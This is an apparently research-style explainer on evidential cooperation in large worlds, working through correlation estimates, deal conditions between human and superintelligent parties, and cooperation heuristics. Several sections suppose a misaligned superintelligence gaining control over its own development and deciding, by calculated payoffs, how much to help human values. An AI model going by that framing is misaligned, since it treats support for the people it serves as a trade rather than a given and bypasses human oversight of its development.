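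Finnveden suspects that the result holds generally, provided that agents can't observe or predict each other's choices. If so, the important moment is when the AI first gains control over its own development. A fairly human-like AI that followed EDT at that point might commit all its successors to helping human values, however alien their reasoning became. Such a commitment probably wouldn't survive if developers or a training process made the changes instead. An AI whose decisions correlated with no human's when it settled its policy would have no reason to let a successor help humans merely because the successor reasoned like the best human thinkers.

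### Why two agents can disagree about the correlation

Each agent calculates *c* from its own probabilities, so an AI and a human can get different values without either making a mistake. Finnveden shows how this can happen with three similar people sitting in a circle. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, and learns whether that person paid before deciding. To start, one of them, chosen at random, gets a made-up report that is equally likely to be yes or no. When deciding, each person has good evidence about the neighbour on their right but none about the one on their left. Each therefore sees themselves as having a lot of influence on the left neighbour and little on the right one, even though all three are equally similar to one another.

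Before an AI exists, people can reasonably treat their choices as evidence about how a system trained on their writing will choose. The AI could later be right not to treat its own choice as evidence about theirs, because it can already see what they did.

These differences affect who gets helped. In another of Finnveden's games, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice raises the chance of the matching choice by 0.5 for Bob and not at all for Carol. Bob thinks he has the same influence over Carol alone, and Carol over Alice alone. If Alice sends money to Bob, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends it to Carol, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, so she can expect to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents. Each of them therefore helps the person who thinks she can influence them.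 Finnveden concludes that an agent probably has no acausal reason to help someone who doesn't think she can influence that agent. Even when she does, the agent has such a reason only if the influence runs in a closed circle of two or more parties.

Whether the AI should help humans therefore depends both on its own figure for *c* and on whether distant humans think their choices are evidence about AIs. If most of the humans who understand ECL share Finnveden's doubts, they will do little for AI values, and AIs will have correspondingly little reason to do anything for human values.

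For a single pair, Finnveden derives an exact condition. Call the amount of good that a party can do for the other, per unit of cost to itself, its leverage. If at least one party can adjust the size of its contribution, a deal that benefits both exists when

(AI's *c* with the human) × (human's *c* with the AI) × (AI's leverage) × (human's leverage) > 1

In his example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, Bob can transfer any sum to Alice, and each thinks that following the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. A deal is possible because 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 is 1.25, which is above 1. If Bob transfers $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents. If an AI instead puts its correlation with a certain human at 0.1, and she puts hers with the AI at 0.01, their leverages would have to multiply to more than 1,000. Large populations change the condition, because each side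 must then also consider agents who share its own values, but it still depends on both sides' beliefs.

The parties can try to find out more. Finnveden lets Alice, Bob and Carol pay 10 cents each to learn whether one of the three influences is total or absent, when each possibility is equally likely. All three know that the others face the same options. Alice's expected results, with the price of the information included in what she pays, work out as follows:

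| Alice's policy | Pays | Receives | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send money to Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Checking her own influence is a bad policy for Alice because, if Bob does the same, he will refuse to send her anything half the time. Checking whether Carol can influence her saves Alice money without this loss, since the matching policy has Bob check whether *Alice* can influence him. A superintelligence that took ECL seriously would therefore have reason to investigate how far its decisions reflect human reasoning, perhaps by studying its own training, before deciding how much to do for humans. Its findings could be a reason to do more for them or less.

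### What language models' answers can show

In *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024), Oesterheld and several colleagues put such questions to language models from several companies. Some of the questions test understanding and have answers no decision theorist would dispute. Others ask what the agent should do in cases where evidential and causal decision theorists disagree. The models differed considerably in their attitudes, but each was fairly consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the questions with undisputed answers tended to favour EDT more.

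Those models are now well out of date, but the results bear on two of the possible sources of correlation. Companies train their models on broadly similar human text, so the differences between models suggest that such text doesn't determine a model's position on decision theory. Better models tended to favour EDT, which fits the idea that good reasoners converge, though the tendency might also come from something shared in how companies train their stronger models. It seems unlikely that the models inherited this tendency from human experts, since specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

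None of this measures *c*, and a direct comparison with human answers wouldn't either. If a model and a person each cooperate 90% of the time, independently, they will make the same choice in 82% of cases, but their correlation is zero. Now suppose the model cooperates 80% of the time, and the person copies the model's choice with probability 0.1 and otherwise cooperates 10% of the time. They agree in only about a third of cases, yet *c* is 0.1. The rate of agreement depends mostly on how often each would cooperate anyway, which doesn't affect *c*.

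If a model in a one-shot game cooperates when told that it faces a copy of itself, and defects when told that it faces a human, it is responding to the description of its opponent. It may do so because it has accepted the evidential argument, because it has read many discussions in which cooperating with a copy is the clever answer, or out of fairness or kindness. None of these reasons would show how much evidence the model's decision gives it about a human's. The model's answers are also only what it says in a test, and it may choose differently when it has something to lose.

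A more informative experiment would alter the argument and test whether humans and models change their answers together. Researchers could strengthen one premise, remove another, or insert an error that only a careful reader would catch. If the same changes moved both groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, that would be evidence that they respond to the same reasons. The experiment still wouldn't give a superintelligence the value of *c* it needs, because *c* depends on what the AI already knows when it decides, which would include the experiment's results.

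## Whether people reason well enough to take part

Even if an AI's decision is evidence about what distant people do, the AI may be unable to use most of that evidence. Nguyen and Aldred mention that an agent can perhaps use only a small fraction of its acausal influence. For example, if someone gives to charity out of kindness, her gift is evidence that people of similar temperament give too, but that correlation played no part in her choice. To use it, she would have to ask whether to give *because* her giving is evidence about others. Her answer, like any decision made because of ECL, would then be evidence mostly about people who ask themselves the same question.

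Her *total correlation* with other people therefore includes everything that makes them choose alike. Her *usable correlation* is the part that comes from decisions made by reasoning about correlation. An AI that learned kindness from human writing might have a high total correlation with kind people everywhere, but only the usable part gives it a reason to cooperate under ECL.

Suppose a distant planet has a million people, and 1,000 of them reason about correlation when deciding whether to help other values. Of the remaining 999,000, 30% help out of kindness whatever the AI does. Each of the 1,000 reasoners cooperates with probability 0.5 if the AI cooperates and 0.4 if it doesn't, so the AI's correlation with each of them is 0.1.

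| Expected number who help | AI cooperates | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| People acting from kindness | 299,700 | 299,700 |
| People reasoning about correlation | 500 | 400 |
| **Total** | **300,200** | **300,100** |

If the AI cooperates, it can expect 100 more people to help, so its average correlation with the planet's inhabitants is 0.0001. Applying the figure of 0.1 to the whole population would give an expected 100,000 more people helping.

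Even 1 in 1,000 is probably too high for a planet like ours, since it would mean that about eight million people on Earth reason this way. At one in a million, the average correlation drops to 0.0000001. That small average doesn't settle whether humans matter, because in a large universe it is multiplied by a great many planets. And if the few people who reason this way include those who decide how to build AI, they control more of what the planet can offer than their numbers suggest.

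It isn't always clear who is reasoning about correlation. A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* pointed out that people vote hoping others will too, although they know their own vote probably changes nothing and doesn't cause anyone else to vote. He suggested that evolution gave social creatures cooperative instincts, which they also apply when their choice has no causal effect on others, and that aliens may have evolved the same instincts. Nguyen replied that the reader was describing how people behave, whereas the explainer is about how they should behave and doesn't claim that humans actually cooperate with distant aliens. The reader also thought that creatures with these instincts might use ECL to explain their behaviour afterwards. If so, they belong in the first row of the table, however well they know the argument. A voter who thinks "if people like me stay at home,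 we'll lose" is harder to place, because she is treating her choice as a sign of what similar people will do, even though she may never have heard of decision theory.

### What people do when they face such choices

Hofstadter's 1983 game comes closest to a test of superrationality. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose once, without consulting the others, between cooperating and defecting. In every pair of players, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

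The game shows that clever people can know they are all in the same position and still not treat this as a reason to cooperate. But the 30% cooperation rate doesn't measure what share of people reason as ECL requires. Some may have cooperated out of generosity, and some of the defectors may have accepted evidential reasoning but doubted that the others thought as they did.

The PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers include a more direct question about the reasoning. In the 2020 survey, by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39% favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favored taking only the closed one. Both shares were about ten points higher than in the results published in 2014. A large minority of these philosophers therefore accept the kind of reason on which ECL depends. They might not act on it in ECL, because the player in Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor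 is reliable, while a person thinking about a distant superintelligence has to guess at a link that may be extremely weak. Philosophers are also a tiny and unusual part of any population.

People without that training sometimes behave as if their choices were evidence. In *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had Princeton undergraduates play prisoner's dilemmas, with a new opponent each time. The cooperation rate was 3% when players learned that their opponent had defected, 16% when they learned that the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the opponent's choice. Kindness alone doesn't easily explain this, because a kind player should be at least as willing to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated. The extra cooperation appears only when the opponent's choice is unknown, which is also when a follower of EDT would see a reason for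 it. But Shafir and Tversky attribute much of the effect to people's failure to think through what they would do in each case. If they are right, the students weren't reasoning about correlation, and a superintelligence couldn't use its resemblance to them.

There is also evidence that people treat partners differently when those partners seem similar to them. Lisa DeBruine, in *Facial Resemblance Enhances Trust* (2002), had people play a game in which the first player decides whether to trust the second, who can then share the proceeds or keep most of them. She showed participants pictures of their supposed partners, some blended with the participant's own face. Participants were more likely to trust partners who looked like them, but no less likely to betray them. This pattern would make sense for a follower of EDT, who can no longer influence her partner's choice once the partner has trusted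 her. A simpler explanation is that people expect those who look like relatives to treat them well. Either way, a similar face is poor evidence of similar reasoning. In a better test for ECL, experimenters would tell players how their partners had reasoned about other problems and vary how closely that reasoning matched the players' own.

### Whether a rough attempt is the same choice

If a person reasons about correlation but does it badly, whether her decision still correlates with a superintelligence's depends on what each of them is choosing. Both could be following Finnveden's proposed method for finding a joint policy, but carrying it out properly takes several steps.

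1. The agent estimates how much more likely every other actor is to follow a similar method if it does so itself.
2. It estimates how much influence each of those actors *believes* it has over the agent and over all the others.
3. From the policies that would benefit everyone on those estimates, it picks one that divides the gains fairly and leaves no way to benefit one participant further without making another worse off.
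4. It checks that others would naturally settle on the same policy, or that the policy still works if their approximations lead them to somewhat different ones.

No human can do this for a universe of unknown agents, so Finnveden's doubts about rough attempts matter. He knows of a case where the method as he states it gives the wrong answer. A superintelligence would presumably find and fix such faults, but a person might keep following the faulty version.

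An approximate calculation can be good evidence of what an exact one would show, unless the question is close. Someone who multiplies 412 by 389 in her head might get about 160,000, when the exact answer is 160,268. Her estimate is good enough to tell whether the product is more than 100,000, but nearly useless for telling whether it is more than 160,000. Similarly, a careful person and a superintelligence would probably reach the same verdict on ECL if the case for it were overwhelming or hopeless. But the case depends on the relative correlation, and people who have studied the question disagree about whether it is high enough. A person's verdict may therefore depend more on her own errors than on anything she shares with the superintelligence.

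One way around this is to make the choice more abstract. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that agents with very different options may all face the same big decision, whether to commit to cooperating with others who do ECL. A person and a superintelligence could both make that commitment even though they would carry it out differently. A commenter on *acausal normalcy*, an essay on norms among distant agents, similarly describes the partners in ECL as everyone who honestly tries to work out what cooperation requires and tries to stick to it. Under that rule, people who reason poorly would still qualify if they made an honest effort.

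But the AI benefits from what people do, and an honest attempt may achieve little. Suppose the AI's commitment makes a person 5 percentage points more likely to commit too, and one committed person in five then does something useful. The AI's correlation with her commitment is 0.05, but its correlation with her useful action is only 0.01.

### Following simple rules instead

People might do better with rules that don't require such calculations. Lukas Gloor recommends such rules, which he calls cooperation heuristics, in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018). His simplest example is to help the values of other superrational cooperators a lot when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them when one would gain little by it. The ideal compromise would weight different values so that everyone gains equally. Gloor tells his readers not to try to calculate those weights, because they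 would have to work out what each value system wants in every kind of situation and predict what partly irrational agents would do about it.

He offers a rough plan instead. A person considers only value systems she can observe on Earth, giving more weight to those with many influential supporters who take ECL seriously. She then adjusts the weights for accidents of history that made some values more common here than they would otherwise be. She finds out what would help each value system most, ideally by asking people who hold it, and drops projects that would set the value systems against one another. Then she specialises in whatever she can do better than other people interested in ECL. She might also spend an hour each month thinking about how to help a value system chosen at random.

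Rules like these are easier to share than a calculation, but agreeing on a rule's wording isn't enough to link people's decisions. Cooperators differ in how common their values are, how much they know and how easy they are to help, and Gloor worries that these differences could break the link. His main concern is what he calls *superrationalizing*, in which a person thinks she is following one rule but a different one guides her behavior.

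He illustrates it with two imaginary groups. The Straightforwardists want things that most other cooperators also want. They decide not to think too hard and to support whatever helps many value systems, and they expect others to do the same. But this rule appeals to them because it happens to favor them. The Complicatedists, whose values are unusual, don't have that motive and may arrive at a different rule. They might focus on even rarer values, hoping that others will be equally careful about theirs. That is also a mistake, because their extra care comes from their own position, which others don't share. Each group expects people who follow its rule to help it in return, but the rule it actually follows is closer to "do what suits our situation".

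Someone might also decide to let dice determine which values she works for, and promise to do something she would hate if five sixes came up in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 7,776, so the promise feels easy to make. If she wouldn't keep it, she should expect that others who reason as she does wouldn't keep theirs either, so she gains nothing from the rare outcomes in which they were supposed to help her. A superintelligence estimating its usable correlation with people would likewise have to consider whether they would follow the rules they profess.

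Gloor allows that humans may make too many mistakes in this reasoning to gain anything from cooperating. He thinks they are safer working on goals that many value systems share, especially if their own is among them, than on goals that matter only to someone else. He also hopes that if people sincerely look for an impartial rule, their remaining biases will be as likely to give a value system too much weight as too little. That may hold for values people can recognise, but it is less plausible for the values of distant AIs, because nearly all humans are ignorant of those values in the same way and would tend to neglect them.

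### Helping values one can't identify

If people can't tell what a distant AI wants, their help may do nothing for it. This is a problem for people too because, as Nguyen and Aldred point out, others have no reason to cooperate with an agent that predictably fails to help them. The agent also can't safely cooperate only with those who know how to help it, because others are then more likely to adopt the same one-sided policy. Nguyen and Aldred recommend cooperating if agents on average know enough about one another's values to make cooperation worthwhile for those they are trying to help.

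A deal requires more potential benefit when some of the help misses its target. In the earlier example of an AI and a single human, the good each could do for the other per unit of value given up had to multiply to more than 1,000. If the human's help reaches the right target only one time in ten and is otherwise wasted, the amounts they could achieve if all their help reached its target must multiply to more than 10,000. The requirement would be higher still if her misses did harm.

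Nguyen and Aldred reply that broad guesses can be enough. Working out an alien civilization's exact values is nearly impossible for people today, but they can be fairly confident that agents who think about ECL tend to want more resources, and hence more opportunities to trade. People can act on that guess by making future AI systems more cooperative. Finnveden likewise considers steering AIs away from spite and from values that make them unwilling to compromise. Such traits could hurt almost anyone the AI dealt with, so people can try to prevent them without knowing what each party wants.

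These guesses work better for evolved beings than for AIs. Evolution probably favors some values over others, which gives people some basis for guessing, but Nguyen and Aldred expect the values of misaligned AIs to be spread more evenly over everything an agent could want. Someone trying to help these AIs can provide resources and willing trading partners, but has little idea what else to provide. Finnveden calls the topic of influencing misaligned AI for the sake of distant misaligned AIs "very gnarly".

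Gloor recommends that people mostly help value systems they know well, because attention is limited and each value system added to the compromise leaves the others a smaller share of every cooperator's effort. If everyone follows this rule, civilizations with completely alien values will likewise help the values familiar to them. Finnveden gives a similar reason for starting with the values of other people on Earth: we can be more confident that somebody holds them.

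Under this rule, an AI trained on human data should help human values, because it knows them unusually well. People who follow the rule will also help human values, and will do almost nothing for the AI's. Any help the AI gets in return would have to come from agents elsewhere who know values like its own, and those agents are unlikely to be human. Human values could therefore gain from the AI's cooperation even if no human decision was part of its reason for cooperating.

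### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

A commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* asked why people shouldn't leave ECL to future AI or future humanity. There is a good case for leaving them the details. Nguyen and Aldred expect much better guesses about others' values once people have met aliens, developed advanced AI, or thought longer about which values evolution and AI training tend to produce. But their main practical recommendation from ECL applies now. If people build AGI at all, it may be important to make it cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not it shares its makers' values.

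A person doesn't need to know what any distant AI wants if she can help build a system that will find out and act on it, which answers much of the worry about competence. Defenders of ECL argue that trying to build such a system is itself a cooperative act. Some civilizations that try will fail, but if enough succeed, all that tried can benefit.

A mere intention to cooperate later is worth much less. Suppose people resolve today that their descendants will spend 1% of their resources on other agents' values. They give up nothing now by doing so, and the analogous choice for an AI would be to make a resolution that also requires it to give up nothing now. If both kept making resolutions and never carried them out, their choices might be perfectly correlated and neither would gain anything.

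An intention matters to the extent that it changes what happens later. Suppose the AI's decision to cooperate makes people on a distant planet 5 percentage points more likely to adopt such a resolution. If they have a 40% chance of keeping control of their future, and their successors then have a 25% chance of honoring the resolution, the AI's correlation with actual help is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.005. People could raise that 25% chance by building the commitment into the AI systems that succeed them. Finnveden's argument about successors implies that someone who follows EDT has reason to commit her successor to cooperating with the partners she had when she designed it, so the commitment would preserve her own usable correlation.

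If the successors are free to decide again, the AI needs evidence about *their* decision. It might well have such evidence, especially if they are superintelligences, but then the successors are its partners, and the people who came before them only made the partnership possible. Waiting is also a disadvantage for anyone who isn't updateless, because learning what others have done reduces her influence over it. People who want to take part in their own right therefore have reason to make an early commitment that binds their successors to cooperate but leaves them free to work out how. Very few people can do this, because it requires a say in how the most capable AI systems are built.

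## Comparing correlation with humans to correlation with similar AIs

If hardly anyone reasons about correlation, a superintelligence's correlation with the average person may be as low as one in ten million. That alone doesn't justify ignoring people, because the AI's correlation with agents who share its values also matters. If those agents cooperate when it does, they stop working full-time on their shared values. But if the AI's correlation with them is equally low, the expected loss is tiny too. Once there are enough agents, whether cooperation benefits the AI's values depends on the relative correlation *r* and on how much good cooperators can do for one another.

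### How much sharing has to achieve

*Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* gives an example with a million agents. Each can either keep $1 for its own values or produce $3 worth of value split evenly among everyone's values, so that 1% goes to its own. Each agent's correlation is 0.002 with the 10,000 agents who share its values and 0.001 with the other 990,000. All value systems are equally common and neutral towards each other, so every agent faces the same decision.

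The agent's values gain about $21 if it keeps the dollar and about $30 if it shares. All but 63 cents of that $30 comes from agents with other values, so the result depends heavily on how strongly the agent correlates with them.

If we replace 0.001 with *r* × 0.002, sharing brings $0.63 + $59.40 × *r*, which equals $21 when *r* is about 0.34. The last column of the table shows how much value sharing would have to produce, instead of $3, to match keeping the dollar.

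| Relative correlation | Gain if sharing produces $3 | Break-even value of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.03 | $1.05 |
| 0.5 | $30.33 | $2.08 |
| 0.34 | $20.83 | $3.02 |
| 0.1 | $6.57 | $9.59 |
| 0.02 | $1.82 | $34.65 |
| 0 | $0.63 | $100.00 |

For most of the table, the break-even value is close to $1 divided by *r*. An agent with a relative correlation of 0.1 should still share if that does about ten times as much good as keeping the dollar. In the example calculation that corresponds to the top row, Oesterheld assumes that all the cooperators' decisions are perfectly correlated and finds that an agent should then give its own values no priority over theirs. In the bottom row, sharing is still worthwhile if it produces more than $100, because the 1% that benefits the agent's own values is then worth more than the dollar it gave up.

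The absolute size of the correlations matters only when few agents share the agent's values. Suppose 500 of the million do. Keeping the dollar then yields about $2.00 and sharing it about $1.50, although *r* is still 0.5. In this example, sharing is worthwhile only if a value system has at least roughly 1,000 adherents. In a universe a million times larger with the same proportions, the 500 become 500 million, and sharing yields about 50% more than keeping. A superintelligence with very unusual values could therefore have reason to cooperate in a vast universe but not in a moderately large one.

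The explainer lists some limits of this model. The model assumes that tiny groups would keep correlating with everyone else even where sharing is a bad deal for them. It also fixes the value of sharing at $3, although cooperators might achieve more when their values are more diverse.

### Humans among better-correlated partners

The example treats all agents with other values alike, but a superintelligence would probably correlate more with other superintelligences than with humans. Suppose that 10,000 of the million agents share the AI's values, as before, and the rest are 890,000 superintelligences with other values and 100,000 humans. The AI's correlation with those superintelligences is 0.001, and its correlation with the humans is 0.00002.

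| The AI's policy | From itself and like-minded AIs | From other superintelligences | From humans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | $21.00 | $0 | $0 | $21.00 |
| Share with everyone | $0.63 | $26.70 | $0.06 | $27.39 |
| Share with everyone except humans | $0.70 | $29.67 | $0 | $30.37 |

The AI does better by sharing with everyone than by keeping the money, so in this case human values would benefit even though the AI's relative correlation with people is only 0.01. But people contribute 6 cents of the $27.39, and the AI would get about $3 more by leaving them out. It can count on the extra $3 only if excluding weakly correlated partners isn't evidence that others exclude it in the same way.

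Sharing is therefore worthwhile here because of the better-correlated AIs, which also make humans look dispensable. Human values have a more secure claim if the AI would gain from a deal with humans alone.

### A deal between two groups

In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when such a deal can exist. His two groups are paperclip makers and staple makers, but the same reasoning applies to a group S of superintelligences who share one set of values and a group H of humans who share another. Under the deal, each member of either group does something that benefits the other group's values.

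| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n_S, n_H | Number of members in S and in H |
| c_SH | How much a member of S thinks that following the deal raises the probability that a given member of H follows it |
| c_SS | The same, for another member of S |
| c_HS | How much a member of H thinks that following the deal raises the probability that a given member of S follows it |
| c_HH | The same, for another member of H |
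| g_S | What S's values gain each time a member of H does its part |
| l_S | What S's values lose each time a member of S does its part |
| g_H | What H's values gain each time a member of S does its part |
| l_H | What H's values lose each time a member of H does its part |

A member of S compares what its values gain from the humans it influences with what they lose through the superintelligences it influences. Its own contribution is negligible among so many. The deal is good for S if

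c_SH × n_H × g_S > c_SS × n_S × l_S

and good for H if

c_HS × n_S × g_H > c_HH × n_H × l_H

If both hold, the product of the left sides exceeds the product of the right sides. Both products contain n_S × n_H, so the group sizes cancel, and what remains is

(c_SH × c_HS) / (c_SS × c_HH) × (g_S × g_H) / (l_S × l_H) > 1

The converse also holds if one side can scale its contribution. If humans do more, S gains more and H loses more in the same proportion. S will require some minimum contribution, and H will accept only up to some maximum. The minimum is below the maximum exactly when the condition holds.

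In Finnveden's example, Alice wants as many paperclips as possible and lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants staples and lives where both cost $6. Alice can therefore make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make only one paperclip for every staple. Each thinks that following a deal makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. If they were the only two, no deal would benefit them both, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 is 0.06, which is less than 1.

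Finnveden then adds huge numbers of agents in Alice's position and in Bob's. Each has an influence of 0.2 over others of its own kind and 0.1 over the other kind. The correlations now give (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.25, and 0.25 × 6 is 1.5, so a deal is possible. Cooperation becomes easier even though the added agents in Alice's position correlate more with her than Bob does. When there were only two agents, Alice was certain to bear the loss from her own choice. Now nearly all the loss to her values comes through other paperclip makers, each of whom she makes only 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate.

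The relative sizes of the groups cancel out because the terms of the trade can adjust to them. Suppose each Alice gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each Bob gives up *k* staples to make *k* paperclips. If the groups are equally large, the Alices gain when *k* is above 2 and the Bobs gain when it is below 3. If there are ten times as many Bobs, both groups gain when *k* is between 0.2 and 0.3, so each Bob does a tenth as much and the Alices receive the same total.

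Disagreement about the numbers can prevent a deal. If each group thinks it is twice as large as the other, the Alices want *k* above 4 and the Bobs want it below 1.5, so they can't agree. Finnveden notes that such disagreements could arise naturally, since an agent may take its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common. His calculation also assumes that everyone in a group is in exactly the same position and knows all the figures. He is optimistic that cooperation could survive considerable variation and uncertainty, though a fair deal would be harder to find.

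### Putting humans into the condition

Nobody has measured the four correlations for superintelligences and humans, so the following values are purely illustrative. Let c_SH and c_HS both be 0.01, c_SS 0.5 and c_HH 0.2. Then

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.001

and the gains, multiplied together, must exceed the losses, multiplied together, by a factor of 1,000. A single superintelligence and a single human with the same correlations would need a factor of 10,000.

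A factor of 1,000 is demanding but not absurd, because both sides contribute to it. If each side can produce 32 units of value for the other per unit it loses, the product is 1,024. That could happen if their goals are easy to combine. For example, a superintelligence that cares only about how much it manufactures might make its factories beautiful to people while losing almost no output. If each side could keep 97% of what it wants while giving the other side 97% of what that side wants, each would give 0.97 for a loss of 0.03, a ratio of about 32 to 1. At 95%, the ratio would be 19 to 1 and the product only 361, too low for a deal. If the two sides want to use the same matter for different things, each loses about as much as the other gains, and the product stays near 1.

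The requirement depends as much on the AI's correlation with agents who share its values (c_SS) as on its correlation with humans (c_SH). If c_SH fell to 0.001, the requirement would rise to 10,000. If c_SS also fell to 0.05, the requirement would return to 1,000. An AI has a high c_SS if the agents who share its values are mostly near-copies, such as AIs from almost identical training runs elsewhere in the universe. If many kinds of minds arrive at its values by different routes, its average correlation with them is probably lower. Other things being equal, humans have better prospects with an AI that wants something simple and common than with one whose values and reasoning are both peculiar to its training.

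The factor of 1,000 stays the same when the average includes people who never think about correlation. Suppose only one person in a hundred thinks about it, and the figures above describe only those people. Averaging over everyone divides both c_SH and c_HH by 100, to 0.0001 and 0.002, and these changes cancel. But the ratio on each side changes. A person who reasons about correlation now has five times as much influence over the average superintelligence as over the average human, while the superintelligence has 5,000 times as much influence over its own kind as over the average human. Finnveden describes this pattern in general terms and expects an unusually high ratio on one side to come with a correspondingly low one on the other.

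He is therefore fairly convinced that the correlation part of the formula is below 1 in all reasonable situations, which would mean a deal always needs real gains. He hasn't proved this, because the four correlations are beliefs of different agents, and he hasn't worked out what it would take for those beliefs to be consistent.

### Why agents might correlate mostly with their own kind

DiGiovanni argues that the ratio is likely to be low. His argument grants an acausal decision theory, so someone can accept the evidentialist case against causal decision theory and still find that ECL doesn't change what she should do. Toward the end of his post, he sketches a model of decision-making on which agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with agents who share their values than with others. An agent that cooperates would then mostly learn that those who share its values have stopped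 working to promote them.

Such a gap could arise if small differences between agents sharply weaken the correlation between their decisions. An agent's decision may be strong evidence about what its exact copies will do, but much weaker evidence about someone who endorses the same decision theory but is in a slightly different situation or a more cautious mood. The agents that remain correlated would then be near-copies, which nearly always want the same things.

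A gap could also arise without such fragility if the same influences shape an agent's values and its way of deciding. A person raised to distrust clever arguments may acquire conservative values from the same upbringing. Values can also affect decisions directly. Someone who thinks most possible futures are about equally good may readily accept an argument for compromise, while someone with one overriding goal will look harder for a flaw in it.

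This second route seems to be a bigger problem for AIs than for people. Human values and human views on decision theory come from many sources, and people combine them in many ways. An AI may get both its goals and its habits of reasoning from the same training run, with the same data and rewards. Two AIs that share unusual goals are therefore likely to share much else, which would raise c_SS without raising c_SH. But an AI that had thought about decisions for long enough might have replaced its early habits with better ones, and then its original training would explain less of what it decides.

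### Why values might make little difference

The contrary argument is that the case for ECL is almost the same whatever an agent values, so a paperclip maximiser's decision should be good evidence about a hedonist's. Finnveden similarly argues that the case for adopting his method of finding a joint policy doesn't involve the agent's particular situation.

Oesterheld gives a more general reason in section 3.1 of his paper. An agent can use a decision theory to pursue any goals, so agents with very different goals can use the same theory. He imagines twenty pure sadists playing the letter game, where the payoff is hours in which to torture someone. If their decisions correlate closely enough, they should cooperate for the same reason that ordinary players should, although it would be morally better if they all defected. He also gives the real example of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik,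 two writers who agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but have considerably different values.

Oesterheld is answering an objection that would make ECL pointless if it were right. Some moral realists think that there are objective moral truths which any rational agent would eventually discover and adopt. In that case, an AI would come to share the values that humans would reach on reflection, and wouldn't need a deal to promote them.

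His argument shows that correlated agents can have different values. It doesn't show that *r* is high, because agents who share their values could still correlate far more. Agreement between two people about decision theory is weak evidence on that point, especially when they have read much of the same literature. Oesterheld acknowledges that values and ways of deciding can be linked in practice, but says the link is very unlikely to be strong enough to make ECL much less relevant. He is also sceptical that people correlate only with close copies, but is more tentative about this because there is no agreed, formal theory for calculating such correlations.

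A survey could at least test this among humans. If a person's ethical views barely predicted what she would do in a prisoner's dilemma against a similar reasoner, that would be evidence against a large gap. It would be weaker evidence about AIs, because training may link their values and reasoning in ways that human values and reasoning aren't linked.

The comparison also depends on how strong the case for ECL is. If it is overwhelming, careful reasoners should accept it whatever they value, and *r* should be close to 1. If it is finely balanced, small differences in temperament or training determine who accepts it, and agents who are similar in these respects will tend to decide alike. Since well-informed people disagree about ECL today, DiGiovanni's worry seems stronger for humans and early AIs than for superintelligences that have settled most of the open questions. However, he thinks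 his doubts probably extend to advanced superintelligences.

Relative correlation could in principle be negative, so that an AI's cooperation made human cooperation less likely. Oesterheld finds this implausible. If someone thinks that 0.1% of the agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then learns that one more of them does, she would normally raise her estimate slightly. She would lower it only if that agent tended to do the opposite of what the others do. Large groups can't consist mainly of agents who do the opposite of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

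### Published guesses

Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* gives one of the few explicit estimates. He guesses that people correlate about one third as much (*r*) with civilizations that don't share their values as with those that do, though he calls himself "pretty clueless" about this. His guess is almost exactly the break-even point in the million-agent example, so a modest error could reverse the recommendation there.

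He combines it with a guess about how far values overlap. He gives a one-third chance that his values will turn out to be fairly simple, in which case about a third of evolved civilizations might share them. Otherwise his values are complex, and he would care about benefits to a distant evolved civilization a tenth as much as about benefits to his own values. The average overlap, *f*, is (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 1/10), or about 0.18. Without ECL, he would therefore give a random civilization's values 18% of the weight he gives his own. With ECL the weight becomes

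*f* + (1 − *f*) × *r* = 0.18 + (0.82 × 0.33) = 0.45

which is about 2.5 times as much. Finnveden warns readers not to take the inputs seriously, and thinks that after much more thought he would probably put the multiplier somewhere between 1.5 and 10. ECL contributes more of the 45% (27 percentage points) than the overlap in values does (18).

Finnveden's calculation covers people and evolved civilizations, not misaligned AIs, so it doesn't give the weight that a superintelligence would put on human values. For an AI whose values overlap with nobody else's, *f* is close to zero, and the formula reduces to *r*. With the illustrative correlations used above, a superintelligence's *r* with humans is 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. By this formula, it would help human values only where it could do at least fifty times as much good for them as for its own.

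The same ratio affects what agents do when their values compete. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden argues that ECL should make people care somewhat less about which universe-wide values win a struggle for influence. The size of this effect depends on how their evidence about agents with the same values compares with their evidence about agents with other values. A superintelligence with an *r* of 0.02 would fight for its values almost as hard as it would without ECL.

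### Deciding without knowing the ratio

An AI that is unsure about *r* can still decide how to act. The gains in the million-agent example are proportional to the correlations, so the AI can average each correlation over the theories it finds credible and compare the averages. Theories that imply more influence affect the decision more, because the AI's choice would make more difference if they were true.

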